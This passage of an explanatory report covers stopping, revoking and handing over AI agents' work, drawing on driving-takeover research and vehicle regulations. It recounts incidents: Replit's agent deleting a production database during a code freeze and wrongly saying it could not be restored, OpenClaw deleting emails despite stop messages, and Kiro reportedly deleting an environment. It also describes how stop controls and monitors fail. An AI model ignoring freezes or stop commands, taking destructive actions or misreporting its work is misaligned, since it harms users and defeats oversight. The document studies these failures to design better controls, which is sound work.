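None of these methods can recall a request that an outside service has already accepted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. The company can stop a payment that the model has only proposed. Once the harness has submitted the payment, the company needs the bank's help to stop it. If the agent has already emailed the payroll to an outsider, revoking its authority cannot undo the disclosure.

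### Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It belonged to SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code during a code freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) appears to connect the warnings to the agent's creation of fake data instead, but in both accounts repeating the instruction didn't stop the agent.

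The freeze existed only as an instruction. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so the agent could write to the live records throughout. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, later tried again to freeze changes. He complained online that nobody could enforce a freeze in such an app, and wrote that the agent broke the new freeze seconds afterwards.

Replit responded by separating the test and live databases and restricting the agent to the test one by default. It now tells customers that work in its editor doesn't directly change live data. An agent with no connection to the live database can't delete it, however the model interprets its instructions. The agent still needs to edit code to be useful, however, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's changes would enforce a code freeze.

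### OpenClaw: a stop message sent to the model

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the older part of a conversation to save space. Compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

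Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone within about two minutes, but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), terminated the agent there.

The agent still had permission to delete email, and Yue could not revoke it from her phone. Her messages probably reached the model as ordinary conversation. In version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run.

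OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists twenty English phrases that abort a run, and the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so by default it would go to the model as guidance the next time the model runs. Even a successful abort does not remove the agent's access to the mailbox.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. That promise is also text in the agent's context, so the next compaction could remove it.

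### Kiro: an engineer's access

Accounts of the Kiro outage conflict. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times cited an anonymous source in February 2026 who said that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon also described the outage as extremely limited, affecting one service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions.

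The two sides disagree about blame more than about authority. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times account, the engineer didn't need a second person's approval either. The agent therefore didn't have to bypass the two-person check, which didn't apply to the role it was using.

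Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But letting an agent use an engineer's role also makes the agent's access harder to revoke, because withdrawing the role locks out the engineer too. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, though The Stack noted that the company didn't specify whether this covers agents.

### What makes a revocation hold

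Replit's freeze needed something other than the model to enforce it, most obviously the harness, but harnesses can fail too. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents, using small programs that contained no model so that only the control varied. Stop controls imply that nothing more happens after a stop, and all six toolkits fell short of this. Some actions took effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled or out of time. In all five toolkits that ask for approval before an action, a second action could run while the first was waiting for approval.

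When Khan added real models, this last fault appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened every time a model requested the combination of actions that triggers it. On a benchmark of more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear, so many users may never encounter it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action has to pass through. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses any further action from it. SoundGate blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. This works only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the invoice agent can also reach the bank through a web browser, the company has to block that route.

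Automatic enforcement also depends on detecting the problem. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside control layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. But when conditions changed while an action was running, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. A person who has already decided to revoke a credential doesn't depend on such detection.

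Yue's case shows why a stop command needs a channel separate from the conversation. A stop button should act on the harness or, better, on the credential, and users should be able to reach it from wherever they give instructions. OpenClaw's abort phrases partly achieve this, because a matching message triggers the abort without waiting for the model to interpret it. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, users should ask the agent to end background processes, so stopping those still depends on the model.

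Revocation also has to cover any authority the agent has passed to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running unseen. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and giving each agent narrower permissions than the one that started it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which revoking one grant of authority invalidates every credential derived from it, so nobody would have to find each agent and ask it to stop.

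OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows how many cases a real product has to handle. Sending "/stop" in the chat cancels the agents that the main agent started, and any that those agents started, but not commands that an agent deliberately launched in the background. If the main agent finishes or times out, the agents it started keep running. After a restart, interrupted agents can resume unless the user explicitly stopped them or the user's access credential has changed in the meantime.

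Cutting off everything an agent started can also stop work that others authorized. Suppose the invoice agent and a payroll agent share a helper that sends payments. *VERA* (2026) argues that a revocation should name the grant of authority to withdraw and leave the helper active for anyone who authorized it independently. The company could then stop the helper from paying invoices without delaying wages.

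The company also needs confirmation that activity has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which three accurate signals wrongly suggest that it has. Before the stop, an agent places a job in an outside queue. The person in charge then receives a message confirming the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue can still pass the job to another machine, which carries it out.

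One proposed solution is for each service that carries out actions to refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn authority, and to account for whatever it had already accepted. In a small set of tests, a job scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. The job did not take effect in two runs where the service also refused the old authority. The service also refused the old authority after a restart, and when it came from a leftover process.

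Zhu and Wang's system reports that activity has ended, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. It never treats running out of time as evidence that activity has ended. An agent's own report shouldn't count as evidence either, since Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. After cancelling the invoice agent's credential, the company may have to treat the evidence as inconclusive until the bank lists the payments it has accepted.

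### When removal does damage

Noam Kolt, whom *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, points out that terminating an agent can cause problems if other people depend on its work. Suppose the invoice agent has dealt with twenty-five of the forty invoices and has just submitted the next payment when the company cancels its credential. A retry will fail whether or not the bank completed the original payment, so the clerk risks paying the invoice twice. If the agent marks each invoice as paid before it sends the money, the accounts may also show a payment that never happened.

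Fourteen more suppliers are still waiting to be paid. At the earlier figure of £50 for each genuine invoice left unpaid, the delay costs £700. One fraudulent payment the size of the timber invoice costs £4,200, so revoking the agent's authority is worthwhile only if the agent has more than about a 17% chance of making such a payment. If a clerk can pay the fourteen by hand that day, at £5 of staff time each, the threshold falls to under 2%. Abrupt removal is therefore expensive mainly when nobody is ready to take over the work.

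The damage also depends on the task. When Yue ended the agent's process, she saved the emails it hadn't yet deleted. But stopping a batch of payments halfway can be worse than never starting it, because someone has to work out which suppliers have been paid.

If the danger isn't immediate, the company can remove an agent's authority in stages. The harness first refuses new payments while the bank settles the ones it has accepted. Someone then checks the settled payments against the accounts, and the company cancels the agent's credential. If each payment carries a unique reference, the bank can recognise a duplicate.

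This approach relies on the harness until the last stage, and Khan's results show that a harness's stop controls can let some actions through. If money is already going to a thief, the company should cancel the credential immediately and sort out the accounts afterwards. In either case, a person or a fixed procedure still has to pay the fourteen suppliers.

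## Handing control to a person, with evidence from cars

Suppose a clerk takes over the payment run after the company cancels the agent's credential, with fourteen suppliers unpaid and one payment uncertain. The company can reassign the task immediately, but the clerk can't safely pay anyone without knowing what the agent has already done.

Researchers have studied this interval most closely in cars. Many cars can steer and control their speed on a motorway, but need the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. A payment run is a different kind of task, but the driving studies show which parts of a handoff take time and what makes them slower.

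### From the request to stable control

A handoff to a person has five steps:

| Step | In a car | In the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car sounds a warning | The harness sends the clerk an alert |
| Notice | The driver looks up from a phone | The clerk opens the alert after a meeting |
| Understanding | The driver sees a crash ahead and checks the next lane | The clerk works out which payments went through |
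| First deliberate input | The driver brakes or steers | The clerk asks the bank about the uncertain payment |
| Stable control | The car is steady in the new lane | The clerk has accounted for every invoice and is paying the rest |

The takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on the subject, reports that researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%. Putting both hands on the wheel isn't enough. Drivers do that about equally fast in every situation, probably by reflex, so it reveals little about whether they understand what is happening.

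The time budget runs from the request to the moment the automation stops controlling the car. The buffer is what remains of it after the driver has begun to act:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

If the car gives seven seconds' warning and the driver first brakes after three, the driver has a buffer of four seconds to get around the crash. A short takeover time therefore doesn't guarantee a good takeover, because it only measures how soon the driver starts to respond.

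The driver's duties before the request also matter. With partial automation, or Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary, whether or not the car gives a warning. With conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver should already have noticed and understood the problem by then, while a Level 3 driver must first work out what is happening. Similarly, one clerk might watch every payment as the agent makes it, while another might do different work until an alert arrives.

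### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Only five studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used a simulator.

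Many of the studies compared two conditions and kept everything else the same, which gives the best evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | 0.29 s slower |
| A warning, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
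| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

A few studies also found that a sound or vibration made drivers about 1.4 seconds faster than a purely visual warning.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, so takeover time isn't a fixed human limit. The highest average, 19.79 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency.

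Drivers who had to supervise the car took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over, and drivers who could look away took 2.80. The gap is surprisingly small, but the drivers who could look away were also more likely to get a warning, which makes people faster, and had more time to respond, which makes them slower. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from supervising drivers.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as a driver might make before leaving a motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated cars travelled at 70 mph and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the fastest driver covered about 60 metres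 before taking control and the slowest about 800. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

Eriksson warned against using results from emergencies to set the warning time for routine takeovers. A driver given only seven seconds to take over may swerve or brake harshly, which is reasonable when avoiding a crash but endangers other people during a routine takeover. Companies could make the same mistake with software agents. A company that tests how fast its clerks respond to an urgent alert shouldn't expect the same speed when the alert isn't urgent.

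### How much warning to give

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow. Suppose nine drivers take two seconds each and the tenth driver takes ten. Their average is 2.8 seconds, close to the figure from the 129 studies. A seven-second budget is more than twice that average, but it would still leave the tenth driver's car with no one in control for three seconds.

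Setting the budget by the slowest person has problems too. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues describes the relationship between warning time and outcome as an inverted U. Drivers with too little time overreact or crash, while those with more can look around and respond smoothly. Beyond some point, extra time adds little safety, and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm because nothing seems wrong yet.

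There is stronger evidence that too little warning is harmful than that too much is. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative proposal that still needs measuring. They expect a moderate decline after the peak, caused mostly by takeovers becoming inefficient and less comfortable. The studies they reviewed differ on where the peak is. Most suggested budgets were between 5 and 15 seconds, but in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

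In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same three researchers (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used a simulator to look for the best buffer. 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with seven seconds to change lanes and avoid a collision ahead, and they all succeeded. Takeovers with buffers of five to six seconds had the best combination of gentle braking, distance from danger and satisfaction, and the gains levelled off towards the end of that range.

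However, everyone had the same seven seconds, so a driver had a long buffer only by reacting quickly. A buffer of five to six seconds means a takeover time of one to two seconds. The good results may therefore reflect alert or skilled drivers as much as the extra time, and the experiment couldn't test any buffer longer than seven seconds. Drivers did say that they wanted more time, and slower drivers wanted the most. For a median takeover time of *t* seconds, the researchers fitted this relationship:

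preferred time budget = 0.86*t* + 6.14

So a driver who needs two seconds to take over would prefer a budget of about eight seconds, and one who needs five would prefer about ten. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds in its production cars. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of five or six seconds, but no driver in the experiment had a budget that adapted this way.

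Another option is to warn people twice, first to get ready and later to act. For example, when the bank first returns an odd response, the harness could tell the clerk that they might have to take over the payment run, then hand it over only if the problem continues. The early warning doesn't require the clerk to do anything, so a false alarm wastes less of their time.

### Takeovers on real roads

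On real roads, drivers often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cars with Level 2 automation, each covering the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About 60% of the takeovers accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop, such as at a red light. The drivers knew these were coming, so the researchers excluded them and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another car.

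When the driver starts a takeover, there is no request from which to measure the takeover time. The driver has noticed the problem and at least partly understood it before touching the controls. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on, usually only a fraction of a second before it switched off.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of six seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the safety margin was smaller after the driver took over, judging by the shortest time to collision in the five seconds before and the five seconds after.

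That doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. They often stepped in because they were approaching another car, and the recordings can't show what the automation would have done. The time to collision also keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how quickly braking reduces that closing speed, then the time to collision changes at this rate:

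−1 + *sb* / *c*²

With no braking, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It rises only once the braking deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. For a gap of 30 metres closing at 5 metres per second, that threshold is about 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. For a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second, it is 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

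The 78.5% also includes declines of any size, even harmless ones. Across takeovers with usable measurements, the median shortest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the takeover to 8.7 seconds after, which is still a wide margin. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The researchers estimated that after five seconds, a quarter of the closing gaps had neither returned to their earlier margin nor stopped closing.

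These were the easier kind of takeover, in which people had already decided to act, and the danger still usually grew briefly. A company should therefore expect an interrupted task to get worse before it gets better, and shouldn't assume the problem is under control as soon as a clerk accepts the task.

### Losing awareness and skill

To start a takeover, a driver has to be paying attention, but automation gives people less reason to. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are needed. They are also left with the rare and difficult cases.

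Skill fades more slowly than awareness but takes longer to recover. A clerk can lose track of the payment run during a ten-minute phone call and catch up by reading the records. But after the agent has made every payment for a year, the clerk may have forgotten how to recall a transfer or which suppliers often send the same invoice twice, and won't relearn this from the records in an afternoon.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to software agents and concludes that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, question an answer or learn about the work. Someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the skill. The paper cites research in which experienced developers became so distant from the code they had to review that they struggled to find and fix even simple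 faults.

The older research on automation provides good evidence for the loss of awareness, and the finding that drivers holding a phone take over more slowly is consistent with it. The loss of skill is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from chatbots, other kinds of automation and people's own reports. A more direct test would measure how well people take over an agent's work before and after several months of supervising it.

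One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. In the driving experiments, a second takeover was a second faster than the first, so practice helps. But those drivers took over twice in quick succession, whereas a clerk might take over from a reliable agent twice a year.

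The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Having the clerk pay one batch of forty invoices by hand each month would cost £200 a month in staff time, at the earlier estimate of £5 per invoice. The company could also deliberately stop the agent partway through a run and have the clerk finish it. That would test the handoff, including whether the clerk can still log in to the bank.

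### When the task can wait

A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second, so the driver has to take control while the danger approaches. By contrast, the harness can usually freeze an invoice agent for an hour with no harm except delay. For many software tasks, the person taking over can therefore understand the situation before acting, and a takeover time of twenty minutes may be safe.

But the freeze doesn't stop the bank or postpone late fees. Outside events, such as the bank's last transfer of the day, determine how long the payment run can wait. A customer in a conversation with an agent may wait only a minute or two. If nobody answers in time, the task needs a procedure that can run without a person.

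The clerk also has more to find out than a driver does. A driver can see most of what they need to know through the windscreen, and a lane change three miles back no longer matters. In the payment run, a request the agent sent twenty minutes ago may make the next payment a duplicate, and the screen may not show that request.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the cost of reconstructing this history, although the task passed from one coding agent to another, not to a person. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks, froze its files and gave them to a second agent. The second agent received either the files alone, or the files with a full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary or structured notes. The table gives the median number of logged events, meaning actions by the model and results from its tools, that the second agent needed:

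| Model taking over | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

Having any record of the earlier work reduced the second agent's effort by 20% to 59%. But the share of tasks solved rose by only 1 to 15 percentage points, and for two of the three models the gains from either kind of notes were small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best kind of record, the second agent solved at most 28% of the tasks the first had left unfinished. So a good record mainly saves the second agent from repeating work, and can't enable it to solve tasks that are too hard for it.

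Taking over a task from the files alone required the most work when the first agent had failed a test and begun to fix the fault, because the files didn't show what it had tested or why it had made the change. Tasks are also likely to pass to a person at this point.

The full log was the most useful record for a model, but probably wouldn't be for a person. It added roughly 80,000 characters to what the second agent had to read at the start, which would take a person about an hour to read. Either kind of notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes of reading. The researchers told the second agent to treat the record as evidence to check, which is good advice for a clerk too.

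Taking over a task requires finding out what has been done and then continuing the work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested models on these skills separately and found that the models best at recovering evidence about earlier work were not necessarily best at continuing it. A clerk might likewise learn that the agent has already submitted the uncertain payment and still mistakenly send it again.

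### What a person needs to know

People can also find an agent's records hard to use. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 users of AI tools and three experts on agents that operate a computer's screen how they kept track of an agent's work. After a long wait, people often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to work out what had happened. The researchers then built a display that uses colors to show the agent's state while the user does something else. When the user returns, the agent stays paused while the display replays its main actions with a spoken summary.

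In one test, 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. The new display led to fewer errors than text updates did, and participants found its summaries more helpful. But the colored display also let them notice problems earlier, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the summaries. Participants were also resuming supervision of the agent, which is easier than finishing its work alone.

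Many hospitals have a standard format for what staff must tell their replacements when they hand over unfinished work at a shift change, and the introduction of such formats has coincided with significant falls in medical errors. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research and on a common account of situation awareness, in which a person needs to know the facts, what they mean for the goal and what is likely to happen next. For example, a clerk who takes over from an agent needs to know that the bank has not confirmed payment 26, that a retry could pay the supplier twice, and that the bank should confirm or reject the payment by four o'clock.

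Bishop and colleagues tested where this information should come from. People worked on a task under time pressure and wrote a report for whoever would continue it, while software recorded what they did. The logs were precise but left out intentions and advice. The reports included those but had gaps and errors of memory. Combining the two preserved more useful information than either alone. A language model that summarised both sources was about as useful as software that first compared them fact by fact, but it passed on substantially more false information.

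The study covered only 13 handovers and scored the reports without giving them to anyone who had to continue the work. The people in it also wrote their own reports. An agent's own report is weaker evidence, as the Replit case showed. For the invoice agent, the harness and the bank should therefore supply the facts, and the agent's account should appear separately as something to check:

| What the clerk needs | In the payment run | Best source |
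|---|---|---|
| The goal and its limits | Pay valid invoices, only to accounts on file | The company's original instructions |
| What is finished | Twenty-five invoices dealt with, including the blocked timber payment | The harness's log, checked against the bank |
| What is uncertain | The bank may have completed one more payment | The bank |
| What remains | Fourteen invoices, with their due dates | The purchase records |
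| Why control changed hands | The company no longer trusts the agent with money | The person who cancelled the credential |
| What to avoid | Retrying the uncertain payment before the bank replies | Instructions written in advance |
| What the agent tried or suspected | It considered the timber supplier's new account genuine | The agent's report, marked as unverified |

Checking needs to be quick. Bishop and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. A clerk who has to phone the bank and wait on hold will be tempted to believe the agent's summary, so a direct link to the bank's record of the payment would help more than a longer report.

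### Transfers from AI agents to human staff

Commercial software already passes on some of this information. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio can give a human representative the conversation history and relevant variables, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The paper found no evidence that any of the three checks whether the recipient understands the conversation.

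The largest direct study took place at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 680,676 customer service chats handled by 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standardized problems while they continued to answer other customers. The remaining 345 worked without the agent. An algorithm could pass one of the agent's chats to the supervising worker, and the worker could also take over unprompted.

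The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the kinds of chat it handled, even though a person was available to step in. Workers maintained the quality of service when the algorithm called them in because a problem was beyond the agent's ability, but they were less successful when it called them in because the customer was frustrated. They also put less effort into those chats, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions.

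Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to timing. A worker can receive a technical problem while the customer is still patient, but the algorithm detects frustration only after it has built up. Workers who took over on their own initiative, before the customer became too annoyed, kept up more effort and limited the damage. They resemble a driver who brakes after watching a gap close, rather than one who looks up when a warning sounds.

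Alibaba assigned the agent at random, so the experiment is strong evidence about the agent's overall effect. It is weaker evidence about why some takeovers fail, because neither customers' anger nor the timing of takeovers was randomized. A furious customer may give a low rating no matter who answers or when. Pay may also have mattered. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus on ordinary chats but appears to have paid by volume alone for the kind of chat the agent handled. That would have given workers little financial reason to work hard on a difficult takeover, although it doesn't explain why they worked harder on technical problems than on emotional ones.

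The agent is also more than two years old and handled less than a tenth of Alibaba's chats. A current one would probably need human intervention less often, so its supervisors would get less practice. And since each worker was already responsible for the chats they took over, the results may overstate how well takeovers would work at a company that sends alerts to whoever is free.

Alibaba's results favor handing over early, but early handoffs produce more alerts, many about problems the agent could have solved. Current designs differ in how long they wait. Claude Code's auto mode turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row, while Chang and colleagues' display pauses the agent only after more than eight consecutive errors. For the invoice agent, a sensible threshold depends on what each further attempt could do. It can retry a failed login several times before anyone needs to know,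 but a single payment with an unknown result is a good reason to call the clerk.

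## Handing control to a fixed procedure

If the clerk is in a meeting and nobody else answers, a fixed procedure can take over the payment run. For example, a short script could check the uncertain payment with the bank, hold the remaining invoices and email the finance office.

A script starts within a second, at any hour, and doesn't have to catch up on the agent's history first. It also behaves predictably, so the company can test it beforehand by running it on last month's invoices or by cutting its connection to the bank halfway through. Testing a clerk this way is less informative, because the clerk may respond differently next time.

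A script handles only the situations its designers foresaw. Suppose it pays every invoice whose account number matches the one on file. If a fraudster has already talked someone into changing the file, the script pays the fraudster, whereas a clerk might have noticed that a local timber supplier now banks abroad. A fixed procedure therefore needs a default for everything its designers didn't list. That default should commit the company to as little as possible, usually by holding the payment and calling a person.

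### When a driver does not respond

Car makers have had to work out such a procedure in detail, because the driver may be asleep when they need to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from UNECE, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The later supplements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* cover matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and don't appear to change the timings below.

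The regulation's term for a takeover request is a transition demand. The car has to issue one as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a fault of its own. It also has to issue one if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the seat belt. The sequence is then:

1. The car gives a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, and stops any film playing on its built-in screens.
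2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, includes vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops. The system then switches itself off, and the car stays where it is until someone drives it.

The system keeps driving throughout, and the driver can take over even during the manoeuvre. The system is therefore still driving if the driver takes ten seconds to respond, and it stops the car if the driver never does.

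If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car keeps control until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. A company could copy this by having the script continue to hold payments after the clerk clicks "accept", until the clerk has opened the bank's record of the uncertain payment.

If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it has to warn the driver early enough to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so at a speed of *v* metres per second it needs at least:

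distance = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

A car that holds 130 km/h for the ten seconds before it brakes covers 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while braking, so the warning has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. A company can set a clerk's deadline the same way. If the bank's last transfer leaves at four o'clock and the script needs twenty minutes, the clerk has until 3:40.

The minimum risk manoeuvre is only partly fixed. The regulation specifies when it may start, how it ends and how hard the car should brake, but the car has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach such a place. Slower systems may have to stop in their current lane.

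A severe failure is harder to deal with because the system that carries out the manoeuvre may be the one that is failing. The car may start the manoeuvre at once after such a failure, but UNECE accepts that the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements.

### When a driver should have been watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. In these systems, the car usually starts warning drivers because they have stopped paying attention, whether or not there is a problem on the road.

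| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2), for a driver who looks away |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's duty | Stay ready to take over | Watch the road |
| First warning | When the system needs the driver | Within 5 seconds of looking away |
| Stronger warning | Within 4 seconds of the first | Within 3 seconds of the first |
| Instruction to take control | From the start | Within 5 seconds of the stronger warning |
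| Automatic stop begins | No earlier than 10 seconds after the first warning | No later than 10 seconds after the stronger warning |

A Level 2 car must begin to stop within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the limit is 25 seconds, or 30 if the driver is still watching the road at first. A manufacturer can skip stages.

Regulation 157 gives the driver a minimum time to respond because the driver was allowed to do something else, whereas Regulation 171 sets a maximum because the car depends on a driver who has stopped supervising it. The difference can be large. When a driver falls asleep at Level 3, the car may take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, spend 15 seconds trying to rouse them, and then wait at least ten more after the transition demand, for a total of at least 55 seconds. The car can drive itself during that time.

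The same reasoning applies to clerks. A company that has told its clerk to do other work should give the clerk time to respond before the script takes over. If the clerk is supposed to approve each payment as it happens, a few minutes without a response is already a reason to stop payments. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to keep driver assistance off for the rest of the trip if inattention causes more than one automatic stop. A company could likewise suspend the agent when its supervisor repeatedly misses alerts, which would at least prompt someone to find out why.

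### The Simplex architecture

If the automation itself may be at fault, the fallback should have its own controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for this in the 1990s, called Simplex. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, and a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have analysed and trust. A switch monitors the system and gives control to the simple controller when necessary. Safety depends on the switch and the simple controller, so engineers can use a complex controller they don't fully trust. In the payment run, the model is the complex controller, the script is the simple one, and the harness or a separate monitor is the switch.

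The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Let *x* be the present state of the system, and let *R* be the recoverable region, meaning every state from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits. Let Δ be the time until the switch can next take effect, and let *N*(*x*, Δ) be all the states that the complex controller could bring about in that time. The complex controller stays in charge only while:

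*N*(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *R*

The simple controller must be able to recover from whatever the complex controller does before the next chance to switch. If that isn't certain, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its simple controller can only brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. At 60 metres, the car is still in the recoverable region. But if the switch acts only every half second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that interval, the car could end up 49.75 metres from the lorry and need 55 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act at about 65 metres. If it could act every tenth of a second, it could hand over control at 53 metres, so a faster switch lets the complex controller, which is the better driver, stay in control for longer.

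The company can write a similar condition for money. Let *U* be the total of the agent's payments that nobody has checked and the company can no longer cancel, *M* the most that the agent could pay before the next check, and *L* the largest loss the company will accept. The agent may continue while:

*U* + *M* ≤ *L*

If *L* is £10,000 and *U* is £7,000, a further payment of £4,200 could exceed the limit, so the script should take over before that payment, even though the company hasn't lost anything yet. If the agent can make five payments between checks, *M* has to cover all five.

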